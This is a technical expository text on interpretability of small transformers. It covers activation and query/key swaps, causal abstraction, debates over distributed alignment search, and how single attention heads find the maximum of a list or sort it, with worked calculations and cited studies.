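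*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) reports a query swap of this kind in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Certain heads in the model's middle layers attend to the items in a list that satisfy a condition in the prompt. When the experimenters replaced such a head's query vector with one from a source prompt that set a different condition, the head shifted its attention to the item in the base list that satisfied the source condition. They stored the query vectors before the model added position information, so the swap transferred the condition without the source prompt's positions.

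Swapping the keys of 9 and 13 in the list 4, 9, 13 leaves their value vectors in place. With the query 6, a ranking head should now attend to the position of 9 and pass on the contents of 9, although 13 is still in the list. A next-larger head should attend to the position of 13 and pass on 13. Under a cut-off at 6, nothing should change, because both numbers exceed 6. Keys may also encode position, so it is safer to take them from a run on 4, 13, 9, where 13 and 9 already occupy the positions that will receive their keys.

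The remaining swap copies the attention weights and again leaves the values in place. If a next-larger head puts all its weight on 13 for the query 11, imposing those weights on the run with the query 6 should change the output from 9 to 13. This tests whether the output depends on where the head attends, but it can't show how the head computed the weights, because the experimenter has supplied them.

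Query and key swaps are examples of a more general method, which changes a vector along one route through the network while keeping the other routes fixed. The number 6 can affect the output through this head's query vector, through other heads, and directly through the residual stream. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives a formal way to state and test which of these routes a behaviour uses. A common version of the method freezes the attention weights at their base-run values, so a swapped vector can affect the output only through what the heads copy.

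### What each rule predicts

For the list 4, 9, 13, the candidate rules predict different responses when the query vector for 6 is replaced with the one for 11 or 15. The table assumes a slope of β = 2 for the ranking rules and a step of B = 5 for the cut-offs. The next-larger rule gives a number k the score 40 − 2k if k exceeds the query and −2k otherwise. Among the rules with a reference token, that token scores 2.5 under the query-supplied cut-off and 0 under the other two. The ranking rule with a reference token subtracts a cut-off halfway between the query and the next whole number.

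| Rule | Query 6 | Query 11 | Query 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 13 (1.00) | 13 (1.00) | 13 (1.00) |
| Ranking, with reference token | 13 (1.00) | 13 (0.95) | reference token (0.99) |
| Fixed cut-off at 8 | 9 and 13 (0.50 each) | 9 and 13 (0.50 each) | 9 and 13 (0.50 each) |
| Cut-off supplied by the query | 9 and 13 (0.50 each) | 13 (0.99) | 4, 9 and 13 (0.33 each) |
| Same, with reference token | 9 and 13 (0.48 each) | 13 (0.91) | reference token (0.80) |
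| Next-larger | 9 (1.00) | 13 (1.00) | 4 (1.00) |
| Same, with reference token | 9 (1.00) | 13 (1.00) | reference token (1.00) |

Changing the query from 6 to 11 distinguishes most of the rules. A ranking head keeps attending to 13, a head with a fixed cut-off keeps attending to both 9 and 13, a head with a cut-off set by the query stops attending to 9, and a next-larger head shifts its attention from 9 to 13.

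No number in the list exceeds the query 15, so a head whose cut-off comes from the query spreads its attention evenly unless a reference token receives it. A next-larger head without a reference token attends to 4, the smallest number in the list, because only the gentle slope still separates the scores. A ranking head with a cut-off and a reference token looks like a plain ranking head for the queries 6 and 11, but the query 15 reveals the cut-off.

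If a head follows a plain ranking rule, swapping the query will have no effect. Swapping the query also has no effect if the model ignores the head, so a query swap alone cannot confirm a ranking rule. The test also needs a key swap, which should make a ranking head pass 9 forward.

### Measuring the result

Researchers commonly use three measures. The shift in attention weight tests the scores most directly. If the query supplies the cut-off, the weight on 13 should rise from 0.50 to 0.99 when the query changes from 6 to 11. This measure does not show whether the output depends on the shift.

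Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted output. Pairs for which the prediction is "no change" can inflate this figure, since swapping a vector that has no effect on the output always matches that prediction.

The logit difference is the model's output score for one answer minus its score for another, for example 13 minus 9. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Makelov and colleagues prefer it because it shows changes too small to alter the top answer. Several components often contribute to the same signal, and if one moves the difference halfway to zero, three like it would together reverse the answer.

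Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a percentage change in the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the favoured answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model's behaviour is practically the same. Reporting the accuracy, the logit difference before and after the swap, and the attention shift avoids most such misreadings.

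### Causal abstraction

Interchange accuracy is based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm describes a network. Each intermediate variable of the algorithm corresponds to a part of the network. The experimenter sets a variable in the algorithm to the value it takes on a source input, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this proportion as the degree of abstraction, because large networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly.

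*Causal Abstraction* gives the example of a network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Only the first pair matches in the base input, and only the second matches in the source input, so the network outputs "false" for both. Replacing the base run's representation of the first pair with the one from the source run leaves no matching pair, and the output becomes "true", as the algorithm predicts.

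Another example concerns "greater than" itself. A small network computes the larger of two positive numbers, a and b, with three units:

- max(0, a − b)
- max(0, b − a)
- a + b

The larger number is half the sum of the three units. For 9 and 4, the units are 5, 0 and 13, which add up to 18, and half of that is 9. The paper merges the two difference units into one true-or-false variable, "a is at least b". The resulting algorithm returns a if the variable is true and b if it is false. It gives the right output for every input, and the paper presents it as an abstraction of the network.

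A swap shows that the difference units do not act as the variable "a is at least b". In a run on 3 and 8, these units are 0 and 5. Copying them into the run on 9 and 4 should make the variable false, in which case the algorithm returns 4. The network instead outputs half of 0 + 5 + 13, which is still 9. No source run could bring the output down to 4, because the difference units are never negative and the sum unit alone contributes 6.5. The network uses the size of the difference but not its sign, so an experimenter could read "a is at least b" perfectly from the difference units and still be wrong about how the network uses them.

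Activation patching is older than this formal account. Makelov and colleagues credit it to two works from 2020, one by Vig and colleagues on gender bias in language models and one by Geiger and colleagues. Later researchers used it to locate factual knowledge and arithmetic, and the swaps on year spans in GPT-2 belong to the same line of work.

### Controls

Replacing the query 6 with 8 should change nothing, because no number in the list 4, 9, 13 lies between them and every rule in the table predicts the same attention for both. A head that only approximates a cut-off may fail this test, since its scores can change gradually with the query. Another useful control is to swap the same vector in randomly chosen heads, as in the experiment on subject heads.

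Experimenters should also run each pair in both directions. If a vector from the query 11 moves a next-larger head from 9 to 13, a vector from the query 6 should move it from 13 to 9. If it doesn't, the swap may only be pushing the output towards large numbers. An average over both directions can hide a failure in one. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trained a swap to change how a language model rated a film review. In one training run, on the 50 pairs that went in one direction, the swap had only 3% of the effect of replacing the whole input. The average over both directions and three training runs was 86%.

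When the experimenter trains the swap, it is essential to test it on held-out pairs, which play no part in developing the hypothesis. Wu and colleagues criticise an experiment that trained and tested a swap on a single pair of facts. Such a swap may only return the source run's answer. They call for many training pairs and separate test pairs. Testing on held-out pairs still does not expose every faulty swap. In the experiments of Tanyel and Ayvaz, trained swaps that had too large an effect on the training pairs usually had too large an effect on new pairs as well, because the same shift worked on all of them.

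### How swaps can mislead

A swap can put the model in a state that no input would produce. After a query swap, the head has a query vector made from 11, while the rest of the network still processes 6. Later layers may react to this combination in ways that have nothing to do with normal inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite 2026 work by Grant and colleagues that distinguishes between harmless departures from normal states and departures that activate hidden routes to the output. The length of the altered vector isn't enough to tell which kind a swap has caused, because even a small change in an unusual direction can activate a hidden route.

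Swapping a head's output can seem to have no effect even when the head normally matters, because other heads can compensate. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that some components are inactive until an experimenter disables another one, and then take over its work. Several heads may also share a task from the start. Wu and colleagues searched the ninth layer of GPT-2 for information about which of two names comes first in a sentence. Swapping one learned direction gave an interchange accuracy of 0% in any single head's output, but about 48% in the combined output of the layer's heads. A failed single-head swap is therefore weak evidence against a comparison, and the experimenter should repeat the swap with groups of heads and check whether the attention shifted.

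The longest dispute concerns swaps of only part of a vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that several of the researchers behind the reply helped to develop, trains a direction in a vector so that swapping just the component along that direction produces the predicted output. This is useful because a network may store a number along some direction instead of in a single entry. With v as a direction of length 1, the swap computes

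new vector = base vector + (source component − base component) × v

where each component is the dot product of that run's vector with v.

Makelov and colleagues show that such a swap can succeed along a direction that the network does not use. Their example network turns an input x into the vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the middle entry plus the last entry, which is x. The first entry is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The middle entry is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is 0 for every input. If x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two entries changes the base run's vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the source run, even though the swap did not change the last entry, which normally carries x to the output.

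They found a similar case in GPT-2. If a sentence mentions Mary and John at a store and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary". Swapping along a direction learned in an MLP reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%, although swapping the whole MLP vector moved it 8% the other way. To test for a dormant pathway, they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero and swapped along the rest. The reduction fell to 13.5%. In a similar test of a direction learned in the residual stream, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they accepted this direction as faithful.

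In their reply, Wu and colleagues object that the test also rejects good directions. In the example network, the last entry is the obvious correct choice, and swapping along it gives 5. After removing the part of this direction that the output ignores, they calculate an output of only 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect. But they leave the shortened direction at less than length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it, as the formula above requires, which brings the output back to 5, so the correct direction passes. The dormant-pathway direction also passes, because a network with a single output has only one relevant direction left after the removal, so this example cannot show whether the test works.

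The reply is stronger on the GPT-2 evidence. The learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which Wu and colleagues read as finding no relevant structure. They report about 85% for their earlier study of Alpaca, which included a test of whether a price lies in a range. They also dispute the word "illusion", because a swap that reveals an unused route to the output still reveals a fact about the network. This is true, but a route that the model uses only during the experiment does not explain how it normally compares numbers.

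In GPT-2, it is more informative to compare the MLP direction with the whole MLP vector, which transfers everything the MLP computed. Tanyel and Ayvaz generalize this comparison by proving that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the vector pushes the output in the opposite direction.

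Across six small language models, a swap trained with DAS had a significantly larger effect than a swap of the whole vector at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. Much of this difference came from the training objective. The usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, and for swaps just before the output it typically produced an effect 1.6 to 3 times that of replacing the whole input. Training the swap to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead produced an effect about 3% away from it.

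Trained swaps are especially risky when the question is about attention. Suppose the difference between the base and source vectors is perpendicular to the direction that a head reads. Swapping the whole vector then leaves the head's score for that token unchanged. But a swap along a direction halfway between the difference and the direction that the head reads also moves the vector along the direction that the head reads. If the difference has length 6 and the score rises by 2 per unit along that direction, the swap raises the score by ½ × 6 × 2 = 6, enough to lift an attention weight from 0.01 to 0.80. An experimenter could conclude that the head compares numbers when it never reads them. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, freezing the attention weights removed 58% of the trained swaps' excess effect but only 10% of the effect of whole-vector swaps.

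They recommend reporting three things alongside any trained swap: the effect of swapping the whole vector at the same place, the ratio of the two effects, and the effect that remains with attention frozen. If swapping the whole vector has no effect, a successful trained swap is not evidence that the network uses that place. The check compares only the sizes of the effects, so it can miss a dormant pathway, as in Makelov and colleagues' example network, where the misleading swap has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole vector.

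Haklay and colleagues apply the same logic to weights by exchanging the QK circuits of two heads, and separately their OV circuits, and measuring how much the model's predictions change. Swapping two heads that follow the same threshold rule should change the predictions very little. Swapping two heads that have no effect on the predictions should give the same result, so the test also needs evidence that each head affects them.

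## Finding the largest number in a list

A head can output the largest number in a list by following a ranking rule, which gives that number the most attention, and then copying it. It does not need to compare anything with the query token. This makes the task a simple test of whether training finds one of the score rules derived earlier. With no MLP in the model, any comparison has to happen in the attention scores.

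### Reading the rule from a heatmap

A transformer with one layer, one head, no MLP and 32-entry vectors has learned to predict the largest of a few numbers between 0 and 63. On the list 35, 14, 47, 61, 38, 54, the last position attends most to 61. Attention from the earlier positions looks random, because training scores only the prediction at the end of the list.

For a version of this model that takes two numbers, we can build a QK heatmap by adding the last position's vector to each query token's embedding and the first position's vector to each key token's embedding. In this heatmap, larger key tokens score higher for every query token. A heatmap built from the token embeddings alone shows no clear pattern.

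The algebra suggests why the position vectors matter so much. Let e stand for a token embedding, p for a position vector and M for the matrix that combines W_Q and W_K. Leaving out the division by √d, the score is

(e_q + p_q) M (e_k + p_k) = e_q M e_k + e_q M p_k + p_q M e_k + p_q M p_k

A heatmap of token embeddings shows only the first term. The third term, p_q M e_k, combines the query's position with the key token. The model always answers at the last position, so p_q is fixed and this term gives each number a score that doesn't depend on the query token, which is exactly what a ranking rule needs. The model can therefore keep its whole ranking in this term, which the heatmap leaves out.

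The OV heatmap has the bright diagonal of a copying head, so once the head attends to 61, the model predicts 61.

### The same rule in 151 models

Gross and colleagues trained 151 models of this kind, which differed only in random seed. Each takes a list of four numbers between 0 and 63 and has one head, 32-entry vectors and learned position vectors. The last number in the list is the query token, but it is also a key token and may be the largest. Training used 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones, and took under an hour on one processor. The models' average accuracy over all possible lists was 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 between models.

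To find out how the scores depend on the two tokens, they applied a singular-value decomposition to the QK circuit. This method writes a table as a sum of components. Each component has one number for every row and one for every column, and its entry in a cell is the product of the two, multiplied by a singular value that sets the component's overall size. The largest singular value averaged 7,800 and the next largest 13. The first component was about 620 times the size of the second, so the scores are very nearly

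s(q, k) = 7,800 × u(q) × v(k) / √32

where u(q) is the number for the query token and v(k) the number for the key token.

The query numbers u(q) are about 0.124 for every token. Substituting this value gives a score of about 171 × v(k), which does not depend on q. The key numbers v(k) increase with k, and the score rises by 1.236 on average when the key token increases by 1.

To find the largest number in a list, the head ranks the numbers rather than comparing each one with a cut-off. If the query supplied a cut-off, the differences between scores would change with the query, but they stay fixed because u(q) is constant. If the cut-off were fixed, v(k) would jump at one value and stay level elsewhere, which it does not.

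The smaller components could hide only a small cut-off at the query's value. By a rough calculation, raising the score of every number above the query by B points would add a component with a singular value of about 115B. (After subtracting each column's average, the step table for 64 numbers has a largest singular value of about 20.4, and multiplying by √32 to undo the score scaling gives about 115.) The second singular value is only 13, so B can be at most about 0.1, which is less than a tenth of the score difference between neighbouring numbers.

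The query slightly affects how steeply the scores rise. The squares of the 64 values of u(q) must add up to 1, so if the values were all equal, each would be 0.125. Their average is 0.1243, so they vary by about 11%. The heatmap has faint light and dark bands along the query axis, and Gross and colleagues infer that some query tokens focus on large numbers better than others. The order of the key tokens is still the same for every query token.

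A key token's position in the list hardly matters in these models. The part of the attention score that depends on it averages 0.31 points, a quarter of the score difference between neighbouring numbers. Setting this part to zero left the average accuracy essentially unchanged, at 0.9993. Position vectors still contribute through the query, where Gross and colleagues count the last position's vector as part of every query token.

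In the OV circuit, full attention to a number raises its own output score about 21.7 points above the average score of the other numbers. In a typical model, every number from about 7 upwards raises its own score the most, but some smaller numbers raise another number's score more. These copying failures matter only when all four numbers in the list are small. About one list in 7,000 contains nothing above 6, or roughly 55 of the 384,000 training lists, so training put little pressure on the model to correct these failures. Such lists are also too rare to account for most of the average error of 0.08%.

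### When smaller numbers outweigh the largest

A difference of 1.236 in score is a ratio of e^1.236 ≈ 3.44 in attention weight. In the list 10, 9, 9, 9, the number 10 therefore gets 3.44 / (3.44 + 3) = 0.53 of the weight, and the three 9s together get 0.47. With nineteen 9s, the number 10 would get only 0.15. (The trained models have position vectors for just four places, so a longer list is a thought experiment about the score rule.)

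The model can still answer correctly when the largest number gets barely half of the attention, because it outputs whichever token has the highest score. Suppose each attended number raises its own output score by 21.7 times its share of the attention and doesn't change the others. On 10, 9, 9, 9, the score of 10 is ahead of the score of 9 by 21.7 × (0.534 − 0.466) ≈ 1.5. The entries on the direct path, which bypasses the head, average about 2.5 points, so in a real model they could reverse this order. With one 10 and nineteen 9s, the score of 9 is ahead by 15, and the model outputs 9.

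Under this simplified copying rule, the answer is the number with the largest total weight, counting repeats. Three copies of the next number down have a total weight of 3, against 3.44 for the largest number, so the rule gives the correct answer for every list of four. The smallest score difference that guarantees this is log 3 ≈ 1.10, slightly below the 1.236 that the models learned. This closeness may be a coincidence, since the training loss also rewards confident answers. On longer lists, the rule first fails with four copies of the number just below the maximum, or with twelve copies of the number two below it. Smaller numbers that are all different take much less of the total weight. In the list 10, 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1, the number 10 still gets 0.71 of it.

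This weakness barely affects accuracy on random lists. Gross and colleagues also trained separate models on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the models for lists of 20 had an estimated average accuracy of 0.995. Even with a score difference of 1.236, it takes four copies of the number just below a single maximum to receive more total attention than the maximum, and only about one in 5,000 random lists of 20 has a single maximum and at least that many copies. A test of the ranking rule should therefore include lists with many numbers close to the maximum.

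### What happens as lists grow

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a single attention head on sets of at most 16 items, then tested it on much larger sets. Each item has a priority and a class, and the model must predict the class of the item with the highest priority. An MLP processes each item before attention, and another turns the head's output into an answer. The table gives the model's accuracy, averaged over ten random seeds, with ordinary softmax and with an adjustment they call adaptive temperature.

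| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

There are ten classes, so an accuracy of 12.4% is only slightly better than guessing.

Veličković and colleagues prove that attention in a transformer with a finite vocabulary must spread out as the input grows. If all scores lie within a range of width δ, the largest exponential is at most e^δ times the smallest. The softmax sum over n items is at least n times the smallest exponential, so no item's weight can exceed e^δ / n. They show that with a finite vocabulary, δ has an upper limit that holds for inputs of every length. The largest weight must therefore approach zero as n grows, even if the head is sharp on short inputs.

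How soon this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found that δ averaged 5.7 across its heads. A head with that δ can put at most 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. In the list-of-four models, 63 differences of 1.236 add up to a δ of about 78. The limit e^78 / n has no practical effect on such a head, but four 9s together still get more weight than one 10. For finding a maximum, the gap between the largest number and the next largest can matter far more than the full range.

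Adaptive temperature sharpens attention that is too spread out by dividing the scores by a number below 1. The gain is small, at most four percentage points in the table. A temperature of zero gives all the weight to the highest score, which helps only if the right item has that score. Veličković and colleagues warn that on large sets the right item often does not have the highest score.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, traced this second problem to small errors in the scores. In 20 networks trained on the same task, the score rose with priority within each class, but each class had its own constant offset. These offsets differed by 1.9 to 6.0 thousandths of the full priority range. If priorities are spread evenly, neighbouring items in a set of 16 are about 60 thousandths apart, so the offsets rarely matter. In a set of 4,096, neighbouring items are about a quarter of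 a thousandth apart, and an item from a class with a larger offset can outscore a dozen items with higher priorities. At a temperature of zero, the networks were right on 36.3% of sets this size, and the offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy to within half a percentage point. With ordinary softmax, these networks scored up to 18.5 points lower than those of Veličković and colleagues, so the 36.3% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

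Mohsenvand avoids both problems by replacing the ranking rule with real comparisons between pairs of items. A modified attention layer counts how many other items have a higher priority than each item, then picks the item with a count of zero. After training on sets of at most 16 items, this layer was right on at least 99.95% of sets of every size up to 16,384, for all ten seeds. A version trained with a soft count instead of an exact one fell to 42% at 4,096 items, but the same weights were right on at least 99.96% once the counting was exact, so the errors came from the soft count and not from the learned comparisons. The layer keeps a vector for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items, so it needs much more memory and computation than an ordinary head.

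A simpler remedy is to scale the scores with log n, as Zhu and Chiang do. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests such a factor in language models that search very large collections of documents, whose failures it attributes to the spread of attention. Suppose the factor is 1 for lists of four. For a list of 20 it is then 2.16, and the difference between the scores of 10 and 9 rises from 1.236 to 2.67. Among nineteen 9s, the number 10 would now get 0.43 of the weight instead of 0.15, but the 9s together would still get more.

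Replacing softmax itself can solve the problem for whole numbers. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, study a family of functions called entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. In the simplest case to calculate, the weight is

max(0, score − τ)

where τ is a cut-off chosen so that the weights sum to 1. Give each 9 a score of 0 and the 10 a score of 1.236. With τ = 0.236, the 10 gets a weight of 1 and the 9s get nothing, however many there are. Under softmax, by contrast, every added token takes some weight from the others. The cut-off τ depends on the scores in the list and not on the query token's number, so the head still follows a ranking rule. If the gap between the top two scores were less than 1, the 9s would keep some of the weight.

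Entmax can also discard too much when many tokens are relevant. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head learn how to rescale its scores with the input length. Of the methods they compared on finding the maximum, this version performed best on longer inputs.

### Proving that the model works

Testing a model on random lists gives an estimate of its accuracy. Gross and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers every possible list, and they used their account of the head to shorten their proofs. The proofs give a lower bound on the model's true accuracy.

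| Proof | Average lower bound | Estimated arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.999 | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2 million |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ lists and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no knowledge of how the model works, and the computation it needs multiplies by 64 with each number added to the list. For lists of 20 numbers, it would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

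The cubic proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the query token (the last number) and one other number that fills the remaining places. For the list 20, 31, 45, 12, the proof keeps 45 and the final 12 and checks lists such as 20, 20, 45, 12 and 31, 31, 45, 12. The head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of 20 and 31 cannot favour a wrong answer more than the worse of the two does when it fills both places. If the model answers 45 on all lists of this kind, it must therefore also answer 45 on the original.

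The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which gives the proof its name, rather than exponentially with the length of the list. For lists of 20, Gross and colleagues obtained an accuracy bound of 0.884 in under two minutes. The bound is below the true accuracy because a list counts as correct only if the model passes on all of its simpler versions. The proof also assumes the least favourable position effects, even when no single list produces all of them.

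Sub-cubic proofs do not check every combination of three numbers. They rely on the ranking rule, under which numbers well below the maximum get little attention. A proof can therefore group these numbers and assume that each harms the output as much as the most harmful one in the group. This approach fails for numbers close to the maximum, so the proofs count the model as wrong on lists where another number is too close to it. About 6% of all lists contain the number just below the maximum, so even a narrow exclusion noticeably lowers the accuracy that can be proved.

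Much of the remaining loss comes from adding worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of the model lowers the correct answer's lead by 10 points when the maximum is 20 and by nothing when it is 40, while another part does the reverse. The lead falls by 10 points in both cases, but a proof that bounds the two parts separately has to allow for a drop of 20. If the second part's effect depends mostly on the maximum, the proof can move the average effect for each maximum into the first part before taking the worst cases. This raised the sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

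The proofs also test the ranking rule. In one variant, Gross and colleagues replaced the QK circuit with its largest component and a worst-case allowance for the rest. The bound fell only from 0.702 to 0.675, so little of the guarantee depends on anything else in the attention scores. Models whose QK circuits were closer to a single component tended to get tighter bounds from the same proof. The OV circuit was harder to simplify because, although Gross and colleagues could see that it copies, they found no efficient way to bound its behaviour without multiplying out its matrices.

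Simplifying the individual matrices inside the QK circuit made the bound useless. The QK circuit is a product of several matrices, including the embeddings, W_Q and W_K. Each is a simple matrix plus a small error, and in the trained model these errors largely cancel. A proof that doesn't explain why they cancel has to assume that they all have the same sign. For example, 32 independent errors of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 0.6, less than half the score difference between neighbouring numbers. In the worst case they add up to 3.2, enough to reverse the order of 10 and 12. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless noise" and expect it to be a serious obstacle in larger models.

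They suggest that future work could replace worst cases with estimates of typical behaviour, which would give up the certainty of a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is pursuing this approach. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* shares a draft by Gabriel Wu that applies it to the same model.

### What swaps should do

The evidence that these models use a ranking rule comes from the weights, the ablation and the proofs, rather than from swaps of internal vectors. Swapping input tokens is less informative here, because the brute-force proof already involved running the model on every list a swap could produce.

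The weights do make definite predictions for internal swaps. For the list 20, 31, 45, 12, where 12 is the query token, they are:

| Change | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Replace the query vector of 12 with that of 60 | 45 |
| Replace the input token 12 with 60 | 60 |
| Exchange the key vectors of 31 and 45 | 31 |
| Impose the attention weights from 45, 31, 20, 12 | 20 |

The second and third changes distinguish the last token's role as a query from its role as a key. Its query should have almost no influence on where the head attends, but its key competes with those of the other numbers, so replacing the token with 60 changes the answer.

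Swapping queries alone cannot confirm that the head follows a ranking rule, so the test also has to swap the key vectors of 31 and 45. If the head follows this rule, it should then attend to the position that holds 31 and copy that number, even though 45 is still in the list.

Lists with a narrow margin could reveal the query's small effect on steepness. On 10, 9, 9, 9, a query vector that made the score differences 11% smaller would reduce the weight on 10 to one half. Steepness varies by about that much between query numbers, so some query swaps might change the answer from 10 to 9. If the same query vector also flattened the scores of numbers far from its own value, this change would not be evidence of a cut-off.

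## Sorting with one head: attending to numbers above the last output

A ranking rule is enough to find a maximum, but sorting also needs a cut-off that moves with the last number written. Suppose a model has to sort 7, 2, 11, 5 and has already written 2 and 5. The next number should be 7, but a head that always ranks small numbers highest would attend to 2 at every step, because its scores don't depend on what the model has written. The next-larger rule supplies the cut-off because it gives the highest score to the smallest number above the query token, which is the last number written.

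### Ten numbers from fifteen

In January 2023, Qi and Zhong studied how small transformers sort during a four-day machine-learning bootcamp. Their write-up is not peer-reviewed. Their clearest case is a model with one layer, one head, no MLP and 56-entry vectors. Each input holds a start token, ten different numbers from 0 to 14 in random order, and an end-of-list marker. The model then outputs the ten numbers in increasing order, and each output becomes the query token for the next.

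There are 3,003 ways to choose ten numbers from fifteen. After about 5,000 training batches of 1,024 lists, the model sorted all 3,003 sets correctly. This alone is weak evidence that the model learned a general rule, because if every set was equally likely, it saw each one about 1,700 times in training and could have memorised the answers. Qi and Zhong argue that the model's structure and weight decay prevent memorisation, and their main evidence for a rule is in the weights.

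### The circuit on a short list

The QK table is upper-triangular: the high scores lie above the diagonal, where the key is larger than the query. Along each row, the scores are highest just to the right of the diagonal and roughly fall from there. Qi and Zhong clip any score more than 99 points below the best one in its row. Their plots leave out the division by √56, so a clipped key gets at most about two millionths of the best key's weight. (An exact step table for 15 numbers has rank 14, so this head has room for one.)

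To see how such a table sorts 7, 2, 11, 5, take some invented scores. A key above the query scores 11 minus twice its distance from the query, the query's own value scores 0, and any smaller number scores −10. The model then works as follows:

1. The marker at the end of the list is the query token. It has no numerical value, so the head only has to favour small numbers, and the model writes 2. (The published plots leave out this row.)
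2. With 2 as the query, the numbers 5, 7 and 11 all pass the cut-off, and 5 has the highest score. The head copies it, and the model writes 5.
3. With 5 as the query, 7 has the highest score.
4. With 7 as the query, only 11 passes.

The model can also attend to the numbers it has already written, so the weights below count both copies of those numbers.

| Query | Weight on 2 | Weight on 5 | Weight on 7 | Weight on 11 |
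|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The numbers already written get little weight because none of them exceeds the query. The head also doesn't need a reference token, because some number always exceeds the query unless the query is the largest number in the list. By then the list is complete and the output doesn't affect training.

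The trained model's OV table has its largest values on the diagonal, so the head copies the numbers it attends to. A key's position in the list hardly affects its score. The query's position slightly favours larger numbers towards the end of the output, where they belong, but Qi and Zhong found this effect too small to disrupt the triangular pattern.

This analysis, which they call a full proof, is looser than the proofs Gross and colleagues gave for the maximum, because it relies on trends in heatmaps and doesn't bound the errors. They also don't report swapping query vectors in this model. Based on the table, replacing the query vector for 5 with the one for 7 after the model has written 2 and 5 should make it write 11 next and skip 7.

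### The same rule in other models

Bagiński and Kolly (2023) gave the same description in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, a hackathon project from the same month. They also trained a one-layer, attention-only transformer on fixed-length lists without repeats. The model attended to tokens in the unsorted list that were greater than the current one, with more weight on those closest to it in the ordering. This pattern was clearest with one head, and models with more heads developed more complex algorithms.

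The agreement between the two projects shows mainly that the result is repeatable, because the teams may have used very similar set-ups. Qi and Zhong took their inspiration from a list of open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which tracks work on that list, includes sorting fixed-length lists as a beginner problem and links to Bagiński's code.

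Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, used a larger range, with lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. One version of their model has a single head. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, a post on the same project, reports that this version reached 100% accuracy after about 100 training steps. The head's QK table has a band of high scores just above the diagonal and a band of low scores below it, and its OV circuit copies. An exact step table for 51 numbers needs vectors with 50 entries, but the head's vectors have only 48, so it must be using an approximation.

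### Gaps that training rarely shows

The triangle in Qi and Zhong's model is flawed because a query q gives the key q a higher score than keys of q + 6 or more, even though the model has just output q and q can't appear again in the sorted list.

This is harmless for keys of q + 7 or more, because the head never needs to attend to them. A list leaves out only five of the fifteen numbers, so the number after q in sorted order is at most q + 6. But q + 6 itself is the right answer when the list leaves out all five numbers in between, which is true of only nine sets, from {0, 6, 7, ..., 14} to {0, 1, ..., 8, 14}.

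Simple counting shows how uneven the training data are. For any query from 0 to 8, 2,002 of the 3,003 sets contain it, and they divide by the distance to the next number like this:

| Distance to the next number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 1,287 | 495 | 165 | 45 | 9 | 1 |

A model without attention could predict q + 1 every time and be right in 64% of these cases. A distance of 6 comes up in only one of 2,002 cases, so correcting the score of q + 6 barely lowers the average loss.

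When a next-larger score combines a step with a downward slope that is too steep for the step, a distant larger key scores lower than the query's own value. In this model, the scores cross between distances 5 and 6.

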